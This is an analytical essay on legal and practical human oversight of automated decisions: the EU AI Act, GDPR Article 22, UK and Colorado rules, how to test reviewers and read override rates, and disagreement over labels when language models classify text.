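The provider must build in the measures that make effective human oversight possible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) explains that Article 26 then requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

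Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve every output. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), recommends in non-binding guidance that a person usually do so in high-risk uses, because harm may be hard to undo once a decision has taken effect. In its example of a smart insulin pump, a doctor confirms or adjusts each dose before the patient receives it. A nominal reviewer is not enough. Similarly, Bauer notes that under the Commission's draft guidelines, adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk category if that person cannot overturn its output.

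The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it.

Suppose a camera system scans 100,000 passers-by and wrongly matches one in a thousand with somebody on a watch list, producing about 100 false matches. If a reviewer wrongly confirms one in ten of these, ten innocent people will be stopped. A second, equally accurate reviewer whose mistakes are independent would reduce that to one. But if the same lookalikes fool both reviewers, or the second has already seen the first one's answer, the number could stay close to ten. The requirement that reviewers confirm matches "separately" is therefore very important. The rule also makes it more likely that a true match will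 be missed, since either reviewer can reject it.

The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. In these areas, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. The text lets lawmakers exempt much more than real emergencies, for which an exception would be easy to defend.

### Who has to prevent automation bias

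As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 is the first provision in EU law to name a cognitive bias, and automation bias is the only psychological bias that the Act names. Their main objection is that the Act explicitly requires only providers to make overseers aware of this bias, although deployers control many of its causes. The provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the deployer decides how many cases each person reviews and whether anyone holds them accountable for mistakes, and also affects how tired they are likely to be.

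Suppose a bank gives each employee 300 credit decisions a day to check. The AI system's provider could display a warning about automation bias with every decision, but it could not give the employee more time. Article 26 requires the bank, as the deployer, to provide "necessary support" but does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read Article 26 together with Article 14 and require deployers to deal with the causes of automation bias that they control. This reading is sensible, but it would be better if the law did not depend on courts adopting it.

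Laux and Ruschemeier also worry that providers will try to meet the duty just by telling overseers that automation bias exists. This would probably not be enough, since the clinicians in the knee study still followed wrong AI diagnoses after the researchers had warned them. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore interpret Article 14 as requiring measures that make automation bias less likely.

Measures that discourage overseers from accepting wrong outputs can also lead them to reject correct ones. The Act does not address this second mistake, so a provider has an incentive to design a system that encourages overseers to override it too often. The deployer and the people affected would bear the consequences of the extra errors. With a very accurate system, even a slight increase in unnecessary overrides could cancel out the benefit of catching more errors.

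Enforcement would be difficult even if everyone agreed on who was responsible. A reviewer who approves one wrong output may have trusted the machine too much, or may have considered the case carefully and made the same mistake. Proving automation bias normally requires evidence from many decisions, and often an experiment. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that courts would have to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the training materials and when reviewers made their decisions. If a log showed that a reviewer had approved 400 applications in ten minutes, an expert would have reason to doubt that the reviewer had read them, even without an experiment.

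The right decision is also unclear in some cases. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss an example in which ten women and ten men apply for a job, and an AI system selects three women and four men for interview. The provider states that each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the system misses the provider's target. Yet an overseer could reasonably decide that nothing was wrong, because seven interviews cannot be divided more evenly between two groups of ten. EU discrimination law does not bind the overseer to the provider's figure either, since courts have relied more on context than on statistics.

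### From checklists to planted errors

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to test whether oversight is effective. An auditor can go through a checklist, or researchers can run an experiment to see what overseers do when the system is wrong.

A checklist for human oversight might cover whether the overseer has had suitable training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. Completing it takes little effort and can reveal real gaps, but passing it is weak evidence that the oversight is effective. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* includes a similar yes-or-no item on whether the provider has documented the system's accuracy, error rates and limits. A provider whose system was right only 60% of the time could truthfully answer yes. Langer and colleagues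 argue that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always justify its choices afterwards.

In an experiment, overseers work with the system for a set time while researchers record whether they notice wrong outputs and override them correctly. Researchers can also compare different screens, explanations or working conditions. Experiments are slower and more expensive than checklists, and they require people who know how to run them. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear result.

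AESIA describes a "forced error" mode, a function that the provider builds into the system to deliberately produce some wrong outputs. The deployer uses it before release and in training to see whether reviewers catch the errors. With the insulin pump, the system might propose an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor would have to reject it and enter the right one. With a system that proposes welfare payments, the error might be an amount that doesn't fit the family's income.

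Bauer argues that a regulator can observe procedures, such as whether training took place, but cannot verify that an overseer is able to override the system when necessary. This is too pessimistic, because testing overseers with planted errors measures that ability directly. The tester should also count how many correct outputs the overseer rejects, since an overseer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

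| Method | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist | Whether training, instructions and controls exist | Whether anyone catches an error |
| Review of logs | Time spent on each output and how often reviewers override | Whether the overrides were right |
| Planted errors in a test environment | Share of errors caught and of right outputs spoiled | How reviewers behave in ordinary work |
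| Planted errors in ordinary work | The same shares under real conditions | Kinds of error that nobody thought to plant |

A good result in a test environment may not carry over to daily work. Reviewers who know they are being tested will probably pay more attention, and they may be interrupted less. The test is also likely to contain many more errors than normal work, and the radiologists who read mammograms missed fewer cancers when cancers were common. The planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, which tend to look plausible. Langer and colleagues warn that results from one workplace may not apply to another either, because checking loan applications and watching an automated vehicle require different skills.

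AESIA recommends using forced errors only in test environments, because they could cause harm in live use. That is clearly right for insulin doses. For welfare payments, an office could add invented families to the normal queue and automatically block any payment to them, which would give a much more realistic result than a test environment, at little risk. AESIA's recommendation seems too strict for cases like this, where a planted error cannot reach anyone.

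### What a pass mark would need

Neither the Act nor AESIA's guidance specifies how many planted errors a reviewer must catch. A useful pass mark would have to be based on the acceptable error rate after review, since oversight is meant to reduce the risk that remains.

Suppose a welfare office's system gets 5% of cases wrong and the office wants no more than 2% to be wrong after review. A reviewer who corrects 70% of the errors and makes 0.5% of the right answers wrong would meet this target, because 1.5% of cases would still have the system's errors and just under 0.5% would have errors the reviewer introduced. The office could use the 70% and 0.5% rates as its pass mark and test the reviewer on 50 planted errors mixed with 600 right answers.

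The reviewer would have to correct at least 42 of the 50 errors to show with reasonable confidence that they correct at least 70%, because the 95% confidence interval for 42 starts at about 71%. By the 3/n rule, they would also have to leave all 600 right answers unchanged to show that they spoil fewer than 0.5%. Most of the reviewer's time would go on these 600 answers, and even a reviewer who spoils only one right answer in a thousand on average would fail this part about 45% of the time. At five minutes a case, the whole test would take about 54 hours.

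The office could divide the cases among its reviewers, but the result would then apply only to the team's average, and one careless reviewer might go unnoticed. It could also accept a less certain result and continue testing with a few planted cases each week. That seems more realistic for most employers, and it would show whether reviewers become less careful over time.

The pass mark also depends on the system's error rate. If an update cut that rate to 0.5%, the same reviewer would leave about 0.65% of cases wrong, so the office would make fewer mistakes without the review. Deployers would therefore have to reconsider the pass mark, and perhaps repeat the test, after every major update. They would also need separate pass marks for the most dangerous errors, since a doctor who catches nine out of ten trivial dosing errors might still miss a potentially fatal one.

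This method works only when the tester knows which outputs are wrong. An unfair hiring decision is harder to plant than an incorrect payment, because people may disagree about whether the decision was unfair. Some discrimination, like the problem at the drug factory whose deviations never received a high risk rating, also shows up only in a pattern of decisions. A reviewer who sees one case at a time could not be expected to notice it.

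### Late standards and postponed duties

Harmonised standards are supposed to turn the Act's general wording into technical instructions. Providers don't have to use them, but once the European Commission has listed a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that each listed standard will include an annex matching its clauses to those requirements.

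The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including accuracy and human oversight, by 31 August 2025, but the work ran late. In October 2025 the standards bodies agreed to speed up the work, and according to Longterm Wiki some drafts could skip a separate final vote if an earlier vote was favourable.

The EU then postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. The stated reasons were the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The regulation also allows the Commission to limit some of the Act's requirements where a product law already gives equal or better protection, and the Commission must specify these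 cases by 2 August 2027. Makers of medical AI may therefore not know for some time which accuracy and oversight rules they must follow.

In July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced EN 18286, on quality management, as the first standard to support the Act. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, after the Commission's decision was published in the Official Journal. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) links it to Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system. A provider that follows the standard will have orderly procedures for testing and record-keeping, but must still show separately that its system is accurate enough and that people can oversee it.

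The standards that would help with accuracy and oversight are not ready. In December 2025, AESIA listed human oversight, logging and transparency as parts of the draft prEN 18229-1. A later list from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité gives oversight its own draft, prEN 18229-3, which is still under development. The accuracy standard was also a draft in January 2026, numbered prEN 18229-2. The Luxembourg list now uses that number for transparency, so the accuracy draft has presumably been renumbered.

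Even after the new deadlines, many systems will be exempt for a while. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the duties apply, it can generally keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. This spares companies from redesigning existing products, but it also gives the maker of a mediocre system a reason to launch early and then avoid major improvements.

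## Automated decisions about individuals and the requirement of human involvement

Some laws on credit, hiring, work and welfare require that a person really make the decision, whether or not the decision is accurate. A lender can break such a law even if its software predicts defaults better than any loan officer. To comply, the lender has to show that somebody considered the case, and courts and lawmakers have had to work out how much consideration is enough.

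### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly serious way, for example by refusing them a loan. The article allows exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, where EU or national law authorises it, or where the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

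Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so organisations have a reason to add a human reviewer. In guidelines from 2018, Europe's data protection regulators warned that a token review would not count as human involvement, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

Companies might also avoid Article 22 by splitting the work, so that one produces a score and another acts on it. The EU Court of Justice ruled on this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score, which expressed the probability that she would repay. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that applicants would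 otherwise have no effective protection, because the agency would not count as deciding anything and the bank would not know how the agency had calculated the score.

The court did not define how strongly a lender must rely on a score. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. But if a bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores, its staff may be following the score, or they may be reading payslips and reaching the same conclusion. The bank could find out by having staff decide a sample of applications without seeing the scores. If they refused only 60 of every 100 low scorers, the score would be determining many of the outcomes.

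### Token review at Uber

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts for suspected fraud was not much more than "a purely symbolic act". Uber said that members of a specialist risk team had taken the decisions, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court did not accept it, because Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, and the drivers had not had a chance to speak to them before losing their accounts.

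The ruling shows that a reviewer's presence is weak evidence of meaningful human involvement. Two employees who review and approve the same fraud alert may have learned nothing beyond what the software reported. A conversation with the driver could have given them new information, such as an innocent reason for an odd route.

*Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026) reports that the Dutch data protection authority has since fined Uber about €825 million over similar practices, namely fully automated decisions to block drivers and a failure to tell drivers about them. The case began with a complaint involving 171 French drivers. Uber is appealing and says people now take part in these decisions.

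### Meaningful involvement in the UK

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but replaced it on 5 February 2026 with new provisions from the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

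The new provisions also allow organisations to automate most kinds of significant decision, as long as they inform the people affected and let them respond, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. Because full automation is now usually lawful, organisations have less to gain from a nominal reviewer, though they could still use one to avoid providing these safeguards.

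In a report published on 14 September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights took the view that the "mere presence" of a person reviewing automated decisions is not enough (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The committee argued that reviewers should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need the practical power to act on that view in the time available.

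The committee's standard is more workable if it means that reviewers should have enough other evidence to reach a different conclusion from the AI's. It would be too strict if it meant that the output should have no influence, since there would then be little point in showing it to anyone. Clinicians in the knee study became much more accurate because they let the AI influence them. The government has not acted on the committee's report. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* notes that the deadline for a response passed without any commitments.

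An older rule of English public law may require more of officials. In a 1976 case about a minister who had tried to overrule Tameside council's plans for its schools, the House of Lords held that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. Suppose a benefits officer suspends a claim because software has rated it "high risk". The officer must decide whether there are good grounds for suspicion, and the rating is little help unless the officer knows what it measures and how often it is wrong. If only one in ten high-risk claims is fraudulent, suspending them all would stop payments to nine honest claimants for every dishonest one.

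Unlike the data protection rules, the Tameside duty also applies when a person takes the decision, so a public body can't escape it by adding a reviewer. But the duty requires only reasonable steps, and judges usually let the public body decide how much to investigate. An officer might satisfy a court by reading a two-page summary of the tool's limits. The duty also doesn't bind private lenders or employers.

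The Court of Appeal was stricter in *Bridges* (2020), a case about police use of facial recognition in South Wales, where it applied the separate duty on public bodies to consider equality. The police had never properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. They pointed out that officers reviewed each match before acting on it. The court accepted that this review was an important safeguard but held that it did not replace a check for bias, and noted that people also make mistakes when identifying strangers.

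### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, may impose duties on a company even if a person made the final decision. It covers software that "materially influences" decisions in areas such as education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public benefits. An output materially influences a decision if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

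The state's attorney general adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, explains what they mean for recruitment. If software scores, ranks or classifies a candidate and the employer looks at the result before or while deciding, the rules presume that it influenced the decision. To rebut this, the employer can offer evidence that the person deciding:

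- independently reviewed substantial information other than the output
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so
- had the authority and expertise to conduct their own review.

Evidence that the employer decided against the output also helps rebut the presumption. In an example from the rules, a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at their AI scores. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. The employer could not rebut it if the manager simply hired the top name on a ranked list.

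It is sensible to make the employer produce the evidence, because the employer can record whether a recruiter spent 20 minutes or 20 seconds on an application, while a rejected candidate cannot know. However, whether the employer rebuts the presumption determines only whether the law's duties apply, not whether the decision was good or fair.

Where the duties apply, the employer has 30 days to send a rejected candidate an explanation of the software's role. The candidate can then ask for a human review, which the employer must complete within 45 days and without help from AI. The Colorado General Assembly requires the reviewer to be trained, consider the available primary evidence, be able to override the decision and not "default to the system output". The employer only has to offer a review "to the extent commercially reasonable", so how much a company should spend on each rejected applicant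 can be disputed. Candidates can also have false information about them corrected, but not a score or prediction. If the software undercounted someone's work experience by a year, they can have that corrected and ask for reconsideration.

California's rules, which take effect on the same day, are closer to Article 22 because they apply only if software substantially replaces human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that a system falls outside them if a reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The hiring manager in Colorado's example would probably meet this test, so California's rules would not apply, but the Colorado employer would still have to produce its evidence.

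Colorado's rules were not yet final in early December. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and a court has suspended enforcement until two weeks after it rules on a challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI. Businesses object to the uncertainty. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) writes for the US Chamber of Commerce that the attorney general's promise to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" is not binding and includes no examples.

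### Green's case against oversight policies

All these laws assume that a reviewer who is properly involved will protect people from a bad algorithm. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), the researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that this assumption is mostly false. His argument can be set out as follows:

1. Governments allow algorithms in high-stakes decisions, despite their known flaws, on the condition that people oversee them.
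2. This protects the public only if overseers can recognise bad outputs and correct them without spoiling good ones.
3. Research shows that people cannot do this reliably, even with explanations of the outputs or freedom to depart from them.
4. Oversight policies therefore fail to protect the public, and they also make flawed algorithms look safe and shift blame onto front-line staff.

Green concludes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that its proposed oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve the plan.

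The argument depends most on the third premise, and some of the evidence for it comes from experiments that Green ran with Yiling Chen. American judges often see a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen asked 554 people recruited online to make such predictions about 25 defendants each, using short descriptions of real cases. Some participants also saw an algorithm's prediction. Their predictions were less accurate than the algorithm's alone, and they were poor at judging both their own accuracy and the algorithm's. Seeing the algorithm's prediction also raised their risk estimates more for Black defendants and lowered them more for white ones.

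A second experiment, *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes* (2021), tested people's decisions as well as their predictions. Green and Chen asked 2,140 people to decide either whether to release defendants before trial or whether to grant government loans for home improvements. Seeing a risk score changed how much weight people gave to risk, which increased the racial disparity in pretrial detention by 1.9% and reduced the loan aid granted by 8.3%. A reviewer who fully understands a score might therefore still decide differently because the score draws attention to risk and away from other goals, such as helping poor households repair their homes.

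The participants in both experiments were members of the public with nothing at stake, whereas real judges know more and may care more. Evidence from actual courts is mixed. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. When they did, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm would have, while the other 10% performed better, apparently because they used relevant information that the algorithm lacked.

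*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomly determined whether a judge saw risk scores in about 1,900 cases. The scores did not significantly improve the judge's decisions on cash bail, but following the algorithm alone would have given worse results than the judge's decisions. These findings support Green's doubts about the benefits of the scores, but not the idea that human involvement adds nothing.

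The best evidence against the third premise comes from child welfare. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about suspected child abuse see a risk score before deciding whether to investigate. Because of a software fault, some of the scores they saw were wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though they didn't know about the fault. Unlike the online volunteers, they had heard the caller and could look at family records themselves.

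The third premise is therefore too broad if it means that people can never correct an algorithm. A narrower version of Green's conclusion still holds. Some reviewers improve decisions and others make them worse, so an agency that relies on review ought to find out which its own reviewers do.

### Appeal, dignity and accountability

There are reasons to involve a person besides correcting errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes several roles that people can have in an automated process, including justifying decisions and taking responsibility for them. Someone who loses a benefit may want to explain their circumstances to an official who can understand them and give reasons. Being heard and given reasons has value even if the decision stays the same, much as a fair trial has value for a defendant who is convicted.

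The dignity argument is a good reply to anyone who would remove the reviewer because the algorithm is slightly more accurate alone. It doesn't justify the quick approvals that Green criticises, because a reviewer who never speaks to the claimant and spends 30 seconds on the file provides hardly any more dignity than the software does.

An appeal serves these purposes better than routine approval because the person affected can supply new facts. But it corrects only the errors that people report. If one in ten people wrongly refused a benefit appeals, and reviewers correct 70% of those errors, 93% of the wrong refusals remain. People who are ill or can't read the refusal letter may be the least likely to appeal.

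Reviewers can also be blamed for decisions over which they have little control. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin describes this problem among social workers who use predictive software. They are blamed for ignoring the data if they override the software and a tragedy follows, but they are also blamed if they follow it and it discriminates. An organisation that wants accountability for its decisions should also hold responsible the manager who chose the software and set the workload.

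### What a reviewer needs and how to record it

A reviewer needs enough time, information that does not come from the system, and the authority to disagree. Each of these can leave a record, but no such record is conclusive.

| What the reviewer needs | Useful record | What it may fail to show |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Time spent on each file, and files assigned per day | Whether the reviewer was thinking about the file while it was open |
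| Independent information | Documents opened, interview notes, and a view recorded before seeing the output | Whether that information affected the decision |
| Authority to disagree | Written powers, past disagreements and what managers did about them | Whether staff fear the consequences of disagreeing |

Workload is the easiest to check. A recruiter who has to review 200 applications in an eight-hour day has at most 2.4 minutes for each, even without breaks. That is too little time to interview a candidate or study a work sample, so the employer would struggle to show that the review was independent, whatever its policy said. Staney points out that many companies bought these tools so that recruiters could work faster.

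It is especially useful for reviewers to record their own view before seeing the system's output. The law firm Ogletree reports that one version of Colorado's August draft would have let employers rebut the presumption with such a record. Htin suggests a similar process for judges, who would enter their reasoning before seeing a risk score and then have to reconcile any difference. Suppose a reviewer and the system initially disagree on 150 of 1,000 cases, and the reviewer switches to the system's answer in 140 of them. The record would show that the system strongly influenced the reviewer, but not whether the reviewer was right to switch. Deciding first also takes longer, which reduces the benefit of using the software.

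Authority is harder to document, because a written power to override has little effect if managers question every use of it. An employer could compare how often it asks staff to explain overrides with how often it asks them to explain approvals. If only overrides need a written justification, staff have a reason to approve the system's output.

### What an override rate can prove

A single override can show that a reviewer had the power to disagree with the system, which is presumably why Colorado counts it as evidence. How often a reviewer overrides the system is much weaker evidence of whether the review is any good, though regulators and auditors may be tempted to judge reviewers by it. Hennis, for example, suggests that a reviewer should depart from the system "often enough to prove the route is real".

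With the symbols used earlier, where e is the system's error rate, d the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects and f the share of right answers that the reviewer spoils, the override rate is:

ed + (1 − e)f

Very different reviewers can have the same rate. Suppose that two of them review a system that is wrong in 5% of cases.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 80% | 10% |
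| Right answers spoiled | 0.5% | 4.2% |
| Override rate | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Error rate after review | 1.5% | 8.5% |

Reviewer A removes most of the errors, while reviewer B makes the results considerably worse. A higher override rate would not be reassuring either. The system is wrong in only 5% of cases, so if a reviewer overrode it in 20%, at least three-quarters of the overrides would be mistakes.

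If reviewers rarely change a system's results, they may be careless, or the system may seldom need correcting. In Poland, job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reported that clerks changed the result in fewer than one case in 100. The clerks may have been approving results without checking them, but the rate would also be right if the software was wrong that rarely.

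The override rate is more informative when the system's error rate is known. If a system is wrong in 5% of cases and reviewers override it in 1%, they correct at most a fifth of its errors. Planting errors for reviewers to catch can measure that share more directly, but this is hard to do for credit and bail decisions. The right answer in those cases is often unknown, because refused borrowers have no chance to repay and detained defendants have no chance to return to court.

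An organisation can still learn something about its reviewers' decisions by assigning cases at random, so that each reviewer gets a similar mix. If one loan officer overrides more refusals than colleagues, and the officer's borrowers default no more often, the extra overrides are probably helping people who deserved a loan. If the officer's borrowers default much more often, the bank has reason to look at how the officer is deciding.

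## Text classification where people disagree on the right answer

Government departments receive many texts, such as complaints and replies to public consultations, and language models can sort them by topic quickly. But a letter about damp in a rented flat could belong under housing or health, and the official sorting it may never learn which was right, whereas a bank eventually learns whether a borrower repays. Testers measure a model's accuracy by comparing its labels with those of human coders, people who have read and categorised the same texts. The coders' labels are also judgments, so an accuracy rate of 70% could mean that the model is often wrong or that many of the texts fit more than one category.

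### One model set up in eight ways

In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) tested GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024, on 1,200 questions that members of Parliament put to British prime ministers between 1997 and 2008. Human coders at the Comparative Agendas Project, which tracks what politicians pay attention to, had already assigned each question to one of 21 policy topics. Yorke took 60 questions from most topics so that the sample had enough on rare ones such as technology.

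Yorke compared eight configurations of this one model. The main one gave the model descriptions of the topics, a coding rule and six worked examples. Others left out the examples, told the model which period the questions came from, or asked it to reason before answering. A competent team could have chosen any of them.

The eight configurations matched the human labels between 68.2% and 70.3% of the time, and none of the differences was statistically significant. However, they did not all give the same label on 24.3% of the questions, a disagreement that a buyer who saw only the accuracy scores would miss, treating the configurations as interchangeable. The table breaks down the 1,199 questions that still have all eight labels.

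| Labels from the eight configurations | Match with the human label | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | Yes | 717 | 59.8% |
| All the same | No | 191 | 15.9% |
| Different | In some configurations | 215 | 17.9% |
| Different | In none | 76 | 6.3% |

Two equally accurate classifiers can still disagree on many items, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. If each mislabels 30% of items, they might make identical mistakes and never disagree, or make mistakes on entirely different items and disagree on 60% of them all. With questions in Parliament, the choice of configuration only shifts some totals. If the labels decided which job applicants got an interview, some people would miss out merely because the employer had picked one of several equally accurate configurations, and the employer could not justify that choice by its accuracy.

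Yorke also ran the main configuration five times with unchanged settings. The setting that normally makes a model's answers repeat was on, but pairs of runs still differed on 2.78% of labels on average, and 65 questions changed label at least once. Changing the configuration had a larger effect, altering 5.0% to 11.6% of the main configuration's labels. OpenAI may have altered the model in the roughly five months between the original test and the repeats, which could account for some of that effect.

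Newer models would probably vary less than GPT-4o and match the coders more often, but they would still have to choose a single topic for a question that fits two.

### Stability, agreement and correctness

A classifier is stable if it gives a text the same label when rerun or set up in another reasonable way. Two sources of labels agree if their labels match, whether the sources are two people, two models or one of each. A label is correct if it is right for the purpose, whoever assigned it. Yorke measures correctness by agreement with the human coders, but acknowledges that the coders may sometimes be wrong.

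On 191 questions, all eight configurations gave the same label and the coders gave a different one. This consistency is weak evidence that the model was right, because all eight configurations use the same model and probably share its mistakes. The result doesn't show that the coders were right either.

In March 2006, for example, an MP described a refuge in financial crisis and women at risk of homelessness, and asked the prime minister to support women facing violence from their partners. The coders put the question under Law and Crime. Five configurations agreed, and three chose Social Welfare. Both labels are sensible. Counting Social Welfare as an error is fair if the aim is to reproduce the project's coding, but not if the aim is to find everything MPs asked about homelessness.

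A team can also raise its reported accuracy by leaving out disputed texts. When Yorke kept only the 908 questions on which all configurations agreed, the main configuration's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, though no labels changed. On the other 291 questions, it matched the coders only about 40% of the time. The filter also removed half of the questions on public lands. A department could honestly report 79% if it also said that the figure excludes about a quarter of the questions and explained who handles those.

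### How to measure human agreement

To judge whether 70% is a poor score, a tester needs to know how often two human coders choose the same label. If they agree 72% of the time, the model is about as good as another person, and if they agree 95% of the time, it is far worse.

The percentage of matching labels can be misleading when one category is much more common than the others. Suppose two clerks each mark 10% of letters as complaints. If they did so at random, they would both write "complaint" on 1% of letters and "not a complaint" on 81%, so they would agree on 82% by chance. Statisticians often correct for this with a measure called Cohen's kappa:

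kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the clerks actually agree on 90% of letters, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, which means their agreement is less than halfway from chance to perfect.

The effect of a minimum agreement level also depends on how agreement is counted. In *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) accept an item into their test of aesthetic judgment only if at least three experts have rated it and their agreement is 60% or more. If agreement means the share of experts in the majority, every item rated by three experts choosing between two options would pass, because at least two of the three (67%) always agree. If it means the share of pairs of experts who match, a two-to-one split scores 33% and only unanimous items would pass.

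The highest accuracy a model can be expected to reach is slightly above the rate at which two people agree, though people often treat the two as equal. Suppose every text has one common reading, which any coder chooses 90% of the time, and one less common reading. Two coders will then agree on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of texts. A model that always chose the common reading would match a given coder on 90%. No model could be expected to do better, because the other 10% depends on what that coder happened to choose. A supplier could not expect to meet a contract that required 95% accuracy on such texts, and a reported 95% would give the buyer a reason to check whether the test answers had leaked into the training data.

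Yorke also examined 37 British and EU documents on checking AI in public services. One British testing framework's illustrative threshold is that reviewers should find more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. GPT-4o, at about 70%, seems to fail. But a reviewer who accepted either label for the refuge question would pass some outputs that differ from the coders' labels, so the model might meet the threshold. Asking whether an output is acceptable also risks automation bias, because the reviewer sees the model's answer before forming a view.

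### Choosing between research proposals

Experts can disagree far more about which research is worth doing than coders do about a text's topic. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested in *TASTE* whether AI models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Two of the three work at Anthropic, an AI company that is interested in this because it might one day want AI to do such research.

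An Anthropic model wrote 135 proposals, which ten researchers scored from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured how often a researcher's preferences matched those of the two people in the other pair, who had not shared the same discussion.

| Judgments compared | Agreement with the other pair |
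|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence only, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence only, after discussion | 68% |

Discussion alone therefore didn't help. Agreement was clearly better than chance only when the researcher had discussed the proposals and reported strong confidence, which was true of 65 of the 353 comparisons made after discussion. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a researcher who met both conditions had scored the proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal about 77% of the time.

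That 77% applies to pairs chosen partly because a researcher felt strongly about them, so it overstates how much researchers agree about proposals in general. The selection has the same effect as Yorke's removal of disputed questions. It is reasonable for building a test with clear answers, but a laboratory that used a model to choose among real proposals would also have to decide unclear cases.

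Recordings of the discussions help explain the disagreements. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, which a conversation can fix. In another 23%, the researchers had different expectations, for example about whether a technique would work in new settings, and an experiment might settle some of these disagreements. In a further 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently, and more evidence might not resolve those differences.

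The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time, and no other model did better than chance. With only 92 pairs, the confidence interval for that 60% runs from about 50% to 69%, and the uncertainty is greater than this because the pairs reuse the same 50 proposals. The lowest score was about 41%, which is compatible with guessing.

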